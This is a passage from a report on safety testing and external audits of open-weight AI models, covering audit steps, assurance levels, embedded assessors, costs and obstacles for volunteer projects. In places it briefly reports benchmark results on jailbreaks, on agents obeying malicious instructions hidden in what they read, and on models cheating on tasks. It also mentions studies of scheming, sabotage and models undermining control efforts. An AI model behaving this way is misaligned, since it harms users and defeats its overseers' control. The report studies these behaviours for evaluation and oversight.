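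Four more tests concern the United Arab Emirates. One counts how often a model refuses hostile requests about the country's institutions and people, including government bodies and members of the royal families. Another uses leading questions about similar subjects and gives credit for a balanced answer instead of a refusal. A local university is better placed than a foreign laboratory to write such tests. But the Abu Dhabi government founded this university, so the prompts are worth checking before treating a refusal to discuss a government as a sign of safety.

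The chat and agent tests measure how the finished models behave with their safeguards intact. The safety check came last, after training and work to make the models run faster, which left little room to act on a bad result. The release contains 380 checkpoints and 23 compressed builds. For the compressed builds, the institute reports accuracy in mathematics, coding and other general skills. Casper and colleagues list compression among the changes that can weaken a model's safety, and repeating the refusal tests on each build would have cost very little.

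### What companies have done

Among companies, OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss is still the most thorough on record, and outsiders influenced it. Before the release, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's plans and made 17 recommendations. According to its model card, OpenAI adopted 9 of them, and it gave METR its reasons for rejecting the rest. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's most urgent recommendations.

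One of the six shows why an outside reader is useful. A developer that wants to release its model has little reason to look for flaws in a reassuring result. The altered gpt-oss had beaten the human baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so its low score on the fourth, which covered errors in laboratory protocols, was the main evidence against a "High" risk rating. METR asked for extra checks that this score was real.

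A second company, the American AI developer Thinking Machines, has since done something similar with two models, Inkling and Inkling Small, as it describes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It gave access to outside testers, including the evaluation company Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. It also fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests and tested those copies for dangerous abilities. The testers found either nothing that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models or safeguards no weaker than those models have. This is reassuring only to the extent that the models used for comparison are safe, and most of them had much less testing.

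Other companies have tested less, or at least published less. Recent releases such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 came with figures on how often the models refused unsafe prompts, but these reveal little about what the models can do once someone removes the refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta has a safety framework but published no assessment against it when it released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025. They also found that the French company Mistral had published only a method for moderating inputs and no capability tests. With no common standard, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

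### An independent tracker

Some outside testing now happens after release, at no cost to the developer. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) reported that a new tracker had found large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. The tracker appears to be the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, which also sells AI security products.

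Gray Swan writes its own tests and keeps the questions private. It has 17 benchmarks and had published reports on 78 models by early December. Some benchmarks measure how often jailbreaks get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Others test agents, for example by measuring how often they obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, or cheat on an ordinary task. The cheating score is an average over 25 scenarios.

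The company also pays members of the public to attack models, so its tests include attackers who adapt. In a contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's family of open models. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 3% chance of breaking the first model and a 70% chance of breaking the second.

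Part of a gap like this could come from companies' filters, if the testers used a closed model through its owner's service and ran an open one without filters. The comparison still gives a fair picture of what a deployer gets by downloading the weights and adding nothing. Closed models also differ widely from one another. On the cheating test, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

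For open-weight models, the agent results probably matter more than the jailbreak results. Attackers can remove a model's refusals after release, but an agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page endangers even honest users who haven't modified the model. A university can't count on this kind of help, because the tracker mainly covers frontier models and its tests are run after the weights are public.

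### Do non-commercial developers test less?

K2-Horizon and Inkling, both released in 2026, are the closest comparison. The institute treats Inkling as one of four rivals to its largest model, which came first or second among the five on most agent and coding benchmarks. Those results rule out the usual excuse that a university's model is too weak to need much testing. Thinking Machines brought in outside testers and tested copies of its model that didn't refuse requests, the two kinds of testing that matter most for a capable open-weight model, while the institute used its own team and tested its models as released.

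The institute disclosed more, however. It published its evaluation software and its scores, including unflattering ones, for every size of model. Anyone can download the weights and repeat the tests. Readers of *A Safe Path to Open Weights* have to rely much more on the company's summary of its testers' findings.

One pair can't show whether companies test more than non-commercial developers, and the companies that test most are unusual. Ai2 and the Swiss consortium look careful compared with DeepSeek or LG, whose reports mention none of the five safeguards in Casper and colleagues' review. A partly non-commercial collaboration between EleutherAI and AISI also ran the most demanding published tampering tests of filtered models, though it did so to study a defence rather than to clear a product for release. On this evidence, the best-resourced companies test more for catastrophic misuse than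 non-commercial developers do, but non-commercial developers look at least as thorough on privacy and training data. There is no good evidence that the average company tests more than the average university.

A missing test result probably means different things for large companies and fully open projects. A large company may run tests on weapons or hacking and keep the results private for security or legal reasons, so a test missing from its report may still have been run. A fully open project publishes its code, training logs and often its failed experiments, so if it has released no sign of a tampering test, it most likely didn't run one. Outsiders can't tell whether a volunteer group that releases weights with a one-page model card ran tests it didn't report.

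A better study would match models by ability and release date, then ask each developer which tests it ran, which of those it didn't publish, and which it skipped. Developers could supply most of this information without being asked. Adding a line to a model card such as "we did not test this model with its safeguards removed" would take little effort, and a company considering the model would then know which test it still has to run.

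## What does an external audit involve, and what does it cost?

An external auditor checks a developer's claims about how it built and tested a model. Suppose a university group releases a 70-billion-parameter model and says in the model card that it removed papers on dangerous viruses from the training data, tested the model with its safeguards removed, and decided beforehand which results would stop the release. Anyone can download the model and test how well it answers questions about dangerous viruses. But only someone who sees the group's records can tell whether it ran its own tests before release, and whether it wrote down its rule before it knew the results.

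### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with a contract, which Brundage and colleagues say should define the scope, the objectives and the auditor's responsibilities. The audit criteria can come from the law, industry standards or the developer's own promises, but there is no generally accepted set for frontier AI that is detailed enough to use. Claims also have to be specific. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, which should name the risks and conditions it covers. An auditor could test the claim "We removed every document containing two or more terms from this list", but "We take biosecurity seriously" is too vague.

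Auditors should record their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, and keep the right to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. Otherwise a developer can pass an audit by leaving out its weakest work.

Next, the developer provides access to the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) explains what different kinds of access allow. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, which is enough to try jailbreaks. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal calculations, which can help reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. White-box access includes the weights, so the auditor can alter the model as well as observe it.

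The auditor also needs to see records and interview the people who did the work. To check the university group's claim about virus papers, it would ask for the filtering code, the list of removed documents and a sample of those that remained, then interview whoever ran the filter.

During testing, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, runs others that the developer hasn't seen, and compares the written policy with what staff did. The auditor might find that the developer ran its tampering tests on an earlier checkpoint than the one it released, or that the filter missed papers in French.

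The developer then sees a draft and can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. The auditor records any objections it rejects. Under OpenAI's principles, companies also get time to fix problems before assessors publish. For an open-weight model, that time is most valuable before release.

The final report should state what the auditor examined, what it left out and why, how confident it is, and what the developer should change. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the developer's board and sometimes to a regulator, and publishing a summary that the auditor attests is fair.

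Auditors also have to repeat some of the work when circumstances change. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in an Anthropic risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published its original review together with an update that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, and promised another update if the final wording materially affected its opinion.

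### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. The levels don't measure how safe a developer is, since an auditor could be very confident that a developer's safeguards are poor. The cost figures are estimates from January 2026 that the researchers call highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
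|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, logs, part of the training data, decision records and staff | Problems in areas it didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
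| AAL-3, high | Several years | The weights of all models, and any record or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor would largely take the university group's word that it had filtered its data, while an AAL-2 auditor would look at the logs and rerun part of the work. The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

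An audit at AAL-1 normally reveals little about the organisation as a whole, because a large company has many other models and internal tools that the auditor doesn't examine. The researchers make an exception for a company that does little besides develop the audited system. Many small non-commercial developers fit that description, so a limited audit can cover more of their work than it would of OpenAI's.

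### Why only part of the scheme fits open weights

Brundage and colleagues limit their scheme to closed models partly because open-weight developers have less need for secrecy, and partly because they rely on different safeguards and make different decisions about them. An auditor of a closed model can check whether filters work, whether staff catch abusive accounts and whether thieves could steal the weights. None of these safeguards protects an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer, so the audit has to concentrate on what the developer did before release, such as filtering data, testing altered copies and deciding whether to publish.

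How much of this outsiders can check alone depends on what the developer publishes:

| What an auditor needs | If only the weights are public | If data, code and checkpoints are public too |
|---|---|---|
| The released model | Public | Public |
| Training data, code and earlier checkpoints | Only from the developer | Public |
| The final model before its release | Only from the developer | Only from the developer |
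| Unpublished results, decision records and interviews | Only from the developer | Only from the developer |
| Security of the developer's computers | Only from the developer | Only from the developer |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets white-box access, which Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-3 when the model is closed. But they may know less about the developer's decisions than an AAL-1 auditor would. A single level for the whole audit would hide that difference, so an auditor of an open-weight model should probably report its confidence in the technical findings separately from its confidence in the developer's account.

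Some checks are almost free when a model's weights are open. At AAL-2, auditors of a closed model need statistical methods to confirm that they tested the model the company is running. With open weights, they can compute a checksum, a short code that changes if a file changes, and compare it with that of the public download. A company can change a closed model at any time, so an audit of it can quickly go out of date. Test results for a downloaded file remain true of that file, although people may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

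Security still matters once the weights are public, even though theft is no longer a concern. An intruder could have planted false documents in the training data or swapped the files before upload, and testing the finished model might not reveal either.

### METR's review of gpt-oss

METR's review of OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible is a small, well-documented example of an external audit. OpenAI gave METR an early draft of its paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on an altered copy of o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. METR and other outside reviewers then questioned the researchers in a meeting. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods but ran no tests of its own.

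OpenAI limited recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk and improved either the tests or the effort to draw out dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain.

OpenAI made several changes in response to METR's 17 recommendations. It corrected a biology test that had overstated performance and reran every model on it. It added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to the training data so the altered model could practise finding the errors. It also published a clearer description of the attacker it had in mind and results that helped distinguish refusals from a lack of ability.

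OpenAI counts nine adopted recommendations, one more than METR, probably because METR lists one of them as only partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of the seven proposals for drawing out more of the model's abilities. It adopted only two of the six for additional tests, which are harder to carry out in 14 working days than improvements to an existing experiment.

The recommendation that OpenAI partly addressed was METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model's risk as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it chose them. METR could therefore judge how well OpenAI had measured the model, but not whether its thresholds were sensible.

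METR's review was also never meant to assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights, so it doesn't amount to outside approval of the release. Nor did it consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

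A small developer could still copy most of this process. It could send its test plan, a few transcripts and its early results to two outside specialists a month before release, and publish their comments with its replies. That would be much less than an audit, but the specialists might find a faulty test while the developer could still fix it.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The most demanding arrangements in 2026 place outsiders inside the company. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk-assessment teams have. It also encouraged employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the publication terms. Anthropic can't veto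 METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine efforts to control them. The team will look at training, testing and use inside the company.

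Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an assessment with tighter terms. Transluce's staff will have six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the reasoning those models write before answering. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused, but not results about internal-only models. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

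OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise during training or when a company uses its models internally. Apollo does embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is strong for companies that run many agents internally, but weaker for a university group that trains one model and publishes it. Even then, an auditor who arrives after training would struggle to reconstruct how the group chose its data.

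### Government tests of released models

Government testing of models that are already public costs the developer nothing. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation comparing three open-weight DeepSeek models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, versus 8% for the American models.

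The results are useful to companies choosing a model, but the agency is part of the US Department of Commerce, whose head used them to argue against relying on foreign AI. Developers who suspect bias can repeat such tests if the testers publish enough detail.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models was free, but it was only a small part of an audit. CAISI could measure what the models did, but not what the company knew when it released them. Governments also choose which models to test and are likely to choose widely used or strategically important ones, so a volunteer group can't count on being selected.

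CAISI and AISI, its British counterpart, also test models before release when companies give them access. Brundage and colleagues report that those tests found problems that developers then fixed. An open-weight developer would have to arrange such a test before publishing the weights.

### What an audit would cost a small developer

There is no published price list for audits of small open-weight models, so the figures below are estimates. They use the specialist rate assumed earlier, $150 an hour or $6,000 for a 40-hour week, and the computing and grading costs from the two testing plans.

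| Work | Labour | Computing and grading | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of test plans and results | 4 person-weeks: $24,000 | None | $24,000 |
| Limited audit, 7-billion model | 10 person-weeks: $60,000 | $1,300 | $61,300 |
| Limited audit, 70-billion model | 20 person-weeks: $120,000 | $11,200 | $131,200 |

The ten person-weeks allow one for agreeing the scope, two for data and records, four for testing, one for a specialist in biology or computer security, and two for the draft, the developer's response and the final report. The larger audit doubles each figure.

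These totals leave out insurance, legal advice and the auditor's other overheads. If those doubled the hourly rate, the larger audit would cost about $250,000, close to the bottom of the range for AAL-1. Labour makes up more than 90% of the cost in every case, so cheaper computing would barely reduce the total. An auditor could save more by reusing a standard contract and the developer's own testing software.

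The same hourly rate gives a rough cost for embedded assessors. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, that is about 100 person-weeks, or $600,000. Six METR staff working at Anthropic for a full year would cost about $1.7 million, assuming 46 working weeks each.

Outside testers of closed models have often had only days to test before a release, and rarely more than a few weeks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a one-month assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For a small open-weight developer, six to ten weeks from contract to report seems realistic, plus time before release to fix whatever the auditor finds.

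### How many auditors there are, and who pays them

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo had 15 to 20. AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Apollo's team at OpenAI would have made up at least 30% of Apollo's January workforce.

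It is not known exactly how many of these people are qualified auditors, because the field had no established accreditation scheme. The term "auditor" is also unsettled. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not claimed to audit anything. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors could cover most frontier developers at the lower assurance levels, but not the highest, by drawing on accounting firms, security testers and universities. They suggest training academics as auditors, which would add people who already know how to test open models.

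An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, because a harsh report may cost it the next contract. The energy company Enron, which collapsed after an accounting scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues recommend several protections:

- The fee doesn't depend on the result.
- Lead auditors own no shares in the developer, and everyone involved discloses their financial ties.
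- The auditor doesn't sell consulting to the same client.
- People who move between developers and auditors wait before working on each other's cases.
- No single client provides too much of the auditor's income. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%.

The income limit is hard for auditors to meet when there are only a few large AI companies to audit. A small developer poses less of a problem, because a $61,300 fee would be about 1% of a $5 million annual income and losing that client would matter little to the auditor.

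Some assessors take no payment from developers. Transluce accepts none for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. METR relies on funding from individuals, charities and government bodies such as AISI. Critics still see possible conflicts of interest and want stronger government regulation.

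Unpaid assessors can still depend on a company for access, and may soften their reports to keep that access. Open weights remove this risk when assessors need only the released model, but not when they need internal records, because the developer decides who sees those records.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, funds run by regulators, levies on the industry and companies that use the models in high-stakes work. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best. An insurer that would have to pay for a model's mistakes has a strong reason to want an accurate audit, but a volunteer group that gives its model away may have no insurer.

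## What stops academic and collaborative projects from commissioning audits?

Even a limited audit costs an estimated $61,300 to $131,200, which is more than many non-commercial developers can spend. A project that finds the money may still lack anyone to sign the contract, an unreleased model to show the auditor, or anyone left to act on the findings. Three projects have described their organisation in enough detail to check for these problems: EleutherAI, BigScience (which built BLOOM) and BigCode (which built StarCoder).

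### What developers say about outside audits

In July 2023, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and four other organisations objected to a draft of the European Union's AI Act that would have involved independent experts in assessing general-purpose models. They warned in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* that this could mean hiring outside specialists, which they called "costly and not necessary" for many models. They also said that experts can already examine open models more easily than closed ones.

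That is true of the finished model, but not of the developer's records and decisions. The six organisations would have accepted the disputed provision for models on the market, but they argued that uploading a model to a public repository didn't put it on the market. A volunteer project would therefore have been exempt from the duty.

Hugging Face was more favourable to audits in its reply to a US government consultation on AI accountability. It said developers' own documentation isn't enough, because a small technical team can only analyse so much. It added that outside auditors can check whether the documentation is accurate. It worried most about the cost of legal advice on formal requirements, which large companies can absorb much more easily than universities and nonprofits. To save money, it suggested that auditors reuse others' existing research on a model and that someone collect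 finished audits in a public repository. As a host of open models, Hugging Face has an interest in keeping them easy to release.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, base their recommendations on risk rather than the developer's budget. Because nobody can undo a release, they want a rigorous risk assessment before anyone publishes a highly capable model, including what people could turn it into by fine-tuning it. They doubt that all developers will do this voluntarily and want governments to enforce it where the stakes are high.

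A lack of money doesn't make a model any safer, so their argument applies to volunteers as much as to companies. However, it covers only highly capable models, and few non-commercial developers have released one. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and campaign groups, made a similar argument in a 2024 consultation. It said every general-purpose model needs some protection against misuse, in proportion to its risk. On that view, a small project can reasonably skip an audit of a weak model, but a lack of money doesn't justify skipping one for a strong model.

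### Grants that pay only for computing

BigScience began with a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. As Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) explain in *BigScience*, the project had no money for anything except computing, so it couldn't pay contributors or buy a licence. Labour makes up more than 90% of the estimated cost of a limited audit, so more GPU time would barely have helped the project commission one.

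BigCode spent little cash, even though two companies, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, backed it. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) lists staff time equal to six full-time employees and 320,256 GPU-hours to train the main StarCoder model, worth about $800,000 at $2.50 an hour. It lists only about $45,000 in payments to outsiders, of which $39,000 went to crowd workers who labelled private details in the code and $6,000 to a meetup. A limited audit of a model half StarCoder's size would have cost more than these two payments combined. But the payment for labelling shows that BigCode could buy outside help with safety when it had planned for it.

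Funders could solve this by adding money for an audit whenever they award computing time. For a project of StarCoder's size, $80,000 would be a tenth of the value of the computing. The funder should set it aside for the audit alone, because a team short of money will be tempted to spend it on training.

An audit is harder to justify for a small model. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained cost about $39,000 each in GPU time, less than the $61,300 price of an audit. A funder would do better to pay outside specialists $24,000 to review the test plans and results, or to buy one audit for a family of similar models.

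### No legal body to sign a contract

For nearly three years, EleutherAI was a group of volunteers who organised on a chat server and had no legal entity. An auditor can't easily contract with such a group, because no organisation is responsible for paying the fee, keeping information confidential or answering for a breach.

BigScience's organisers considered setting up a legal entity but decided it would take too long. Akiki and colleagues also saw advantages in staying informal. Industry researchers could join without asking their managers to approve membership of a consortium, but companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to take part.

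A project can avoid founding its own organisation by using a fiscal host, an established nonprofit that holds money and signs contracts on its behalf. Conda-forge, a volunteer-run collection of software packages, uses NumFOCUS, a charity for scientific software, as its fiscal host. According to the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF, 2026), a small nonprofit that arranges security audits, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for an audit of conda-forge that found seven vulnerabilities, one of them critical.

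A project's supporters can also pay for an audit. No company or foundation owns Bitcoin Core, the main software behind the bitcoin network. Two organisations that fund its developers, Brink and Chaincode Labs, paid the security firm Quarkslab to audit part of it, and OSTIF published the result in November 2025.

These arrangements provide someone to sign the contract and pay the fee. However, a fiscal host can't force volunteers to hand over records or wait for the auditor's report. It might also refuse to accept legal responsibility for a model that could help someone make a weapon, which is a much less familiar risk than a bug in a software package.

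### No one with authority to delay a release

An auditor who finds a serious problem needs to tell someone who can stop the release. BigScience made decisions by consensus, trying to resolve the concerns of everyone affected before moving on. Its members also had to train their model, BLOOM, while the supercomputer was available. When a deadline forced a decision, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to the problem. Members could raise objections, but it isn't clear who could have delayed BLOOM's release by two months for an audit.

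BigCode, run by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, had a clearer structure. A steering committee led by one person from each company made the final decision when a working group couldn't agree, and the companies' research agreement set out what the project covered. An auditor would have known whom to contact, and those people could have delayed StarCoder's release.

A collective without such a committee could appoint two or three release stewards before training starts. They should have written authority to delay the release, and only they should have copies of the final weights, since any volunteer with a copy could upload the model. Restricting copies is easiest when one organisation runs the computers, as Hugging Face did for StarCoder.

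Stewards may still give in to friends who have worked on a model for a year and want to see it released. A board drawn from several projects would be harder to pressure, but Hugging Face noted in 2024 that nobody had answered calls for boards to make release decisions collectively. Such a board could also delay only the projects that had agreed to obey it.

### Work done in public

EleutherAI held almost all of its discussions in public channels. Phang and colleagues describe only a few private ones, for administration and moderation. This openness could help an auditor, who could read months of dated decisions without signing a nondisclosure agreement. But a public channel would be a poor place to discuss a draft finding that explains how to misuse the model. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check every conversation for dangerous information as carefully as they checked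 major releases.

Publishing weights during training causes a worse problem, because the auditor then has no private version to examine. But a project can discuss its work openly without releasing its weights early. EleutherAI's Pythia project eventually published 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 models. A team can publish a series like that just as easily after an audit, and researchers can still study every stage of training.

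BigCode was committed to openness but kept some material private. It gave only the people responsible for the project access to its original 102 terabytes of code, and shared its labelled examples of private details only with researchers it had approved. Hugging Face offers the same kind of controlled access for models, so a team could share its final weights only with an auditor for the six to ten weeks a small audit might take.

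Late checkpoints must also stay private, since they can be nearly as capable as the finished model. Phang and colleagues worried about better-funded laboratories taking ideas from their public discussions and publishing first, and a two-month wait would give those laboratories more time to do so. This risk is a reason to prepare the audit during training and keep the wait as short as possible.

### Students and volunteers who leave

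BigScience's organised work ended with a workshop on 27 May 2022. BLOOM came out in early July, so an audit of the finished model would have started just as people were moving on. More than 1,200 people had registered, but Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the published work from only 365. When they surveyed participants at the end, 24 answered. An auditor trying to arrange interviews might have had a similarly low response.

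University laboratories lose people more predictably. The student who filtered the training data may have graduated by the time anyone asks why they kept a set of virology papers. In both cases, the auditor can still examine the code and data but has to guess the reasons for such decisions.

Good records replace some of what people would have told an auditor. BigScience kept its working documents on a shared drive and made many technical decisions on GitHub, which records who made each change and when. It also had a full-time and a part-time project manager, both paid by Hugging Face, and Akiki and colleagues strongly recommend that future projects pay for project managers early on. BigCode went further and published an account of its decisions, data and spending.

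Records often leave out the options a team rejected, so an auditor should also interview team members as each stage finishes. Four hours with the data team at $150 an hour would cost $600, far less than reconstructing its decisions a year later. Interviewing at each stage works only if the project has chosen an auditor before training begins.

### No staff to fix what an auditor finds

EleutherAI and its co-signatories said in the 2023 paper that a typical volunteer project lacks the money and people to run a quality management system. Such a system needs dedicated staff who know both the law and the technology. Without them, an audit may only expose problems that nobody will fix.

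The time and money needed to correct a problem depend on where it lies. A false statement in a model card takes minutes to change. A few more days of fine-tuning might improve the model's answers to distressed users. But if the training data gave the model dangerous knowledge, the reliable fix may be to filter the data and train again. For StarCoder, retraining would have meant repeating about $800,000 of computing.

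Open-source software auditors have tried to make their findings easier to act on. Amir Montazery, OSTIF's managing director, says its audits are mainly meant to help maintainers, the people who keep a project's code working. OSTIF therefore includes fixes in the audit programme instead of leaving them to the maintainers. It estimates that each fix or new testing tool costs about $6,592 on average.

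A repair fund of that size would cover only small improvements to a model that costs $800,000 to retrain. Withholding the weights is the only response every project can afford. Before paying for an audit, a team should therefore write down which findings would lead it to withhold them. A team that would release the model regardless of the findings should not pay for an audit.

### Auditors who know the developers

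Few people understand both open-model training and safety testing, and many of them have worked together. Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, jointly led BigCode and hosts both projects' models. Yacine Jernite, a Hugging Face researcher, co-wrote each project's account of its own work, as well as the company's advice to the US government on audits. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI gave feedback on the paper by Seger and colleagues, which argues against releasing some models.

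This doesn't suggest that any of them acted improperly, and criticism between people who disagree is healthy. But reviewers may go easy on former colleagues, or on people who might hire them or review their next paper. Readers outside the field may also distrust a favourable report, even if the reviewer was strict.

Hugging Face argues that access should go especially to outside testers with no direct relationship to the developer. An intermediary can help by choosing the auditor, as OSTIF does for software. Eight security firms carried out OSTIF's audits in 2025. AI has far fewer specialists to choose from, so it might be better to pair one who knows open models with an experienced security auditor from outside AI. Both should disclose their past work with the developers.

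### What audits of open-source software have achieved

Open-source software has had many of the same problems, and foundations, companies and government agencies have worked around them by paying for audits through the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF). OSTIF agrees the scope, compares proposals from security firms and manages the work, and the project's maintainers fix what the chosen firm finds. OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24 published audits and ten funders, and puts OSTIF's own overheads at about 13% of spending.

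The table compares OSTIF's total for 2025 with the programmes of two of its funders, the Sovereign Tech Agency and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts software that companies use to run large online services. The results for CNCF's programme come from OSTIF's *2025 CNCF Managed Audit Program Report* (2026), and its spending comes from CNCF (2024). Some audits may appear in more than one row.

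| Programme | Money | Critical and high-severity findings | Lesser findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSTIF, all audits in 2025 | $2.8 million | 16, all fixed | 34 medium, all fixed; 181 low or informational, 80% fixed |
| Sovereign Tech Agency | $642,000 | 6, all fixed | 21 medium, all fixed; 39 low or informational, 95% fixed |
| CNCF, 2021 to 2025 | Several million dollars in the first three years | 131, all fixed | 404 reported |

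OSTIF has put the average cost of its audits at about $74,000. Dividing its 2025 spending by the number of published audits gives about $117,000, though some of that money paid for other work. Both figures are within the range estimated for a limited audit of an open-weight model. So funders already pay this much to audit software that is given away, and its developers fix nearly all the important problems the audits find.

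CNCF also gives projects a reason to cooperate with auditors. It has audited 33 of its more established projects, and by the end of 2024, 13 projects had reached its highest status after an audit. Volunteers can't always be paid, but many care about recognition, so a model-hosting site could offer a similar mark to developers who allow an audit before release.

The comparison with software audits has limits. A software team can correct a few lines of code and send users an update, but Seger and colleagues point out that flaws in a model are often hard to fix and that people can keep using the old version. Someone who wants to exploit a flaw will keep the old version. An audit of dangerous capabilities therefore loses much of its value once the weights are public, whereas a software audit is useful even years after release.

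Software auditors also have established ways to rate a vulnerability, while AI auditors have no agreed criteria. Funders concentrate on software that many others depend on. According to OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), more than 60 critical projects received direct funding for security work that year. A university's research model with a few hundred users wouldn't qualify, even if it was unusually good at designing toxins. A fund for model audits would have to consider a model's possible danger as well as its popularity.

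### Help that costs the developer nothing

Public institutes such as AISI and CAISI can test models for free. EleutherAI's work with AISI on data filtering shows that a small nonprofit can cooperate with one. But even without a fee, the project still needs a private copy of the model and someone who can delay its release.

Projects could also review each other. Suppose three university groups each plan a release in the same year. The first reviews the second's test plan and results, the second reviews the third's, and the third reviews the first's. No group reviews its own reviewer, which reduces the temptation to trade favorable reports. Each review would take about four person-weeks, worth $24,000 at specialist rates, but the groups would not pay each other.

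Peer reviewers are likely to notice a broken test or a missing language, but they have less reason to question an assumption the whole field shares, such as that open release is good. Peer review is therefore useful for checking test methods but is a poor substitute for an independent view on whether to publish.

Volunteer testers need protection more than permission, so researchers have proposed safe harbours, in which a developer promises not to punish people who test its models in good faith. The promise matters less for open weights, but it could still help where a licence restricts use. BigCode's licence for SantaCoder, StarCoder's smaller predecessor, prohibited generating malware, which a security tester might ask the model to do. Adding a sentence to the licence to allow good-faith testing would cost nothing and remove the doubt about such requests, but testers would still be unpaid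 and wouldn't get the model before release.

### A laboratory, a collective and an institute

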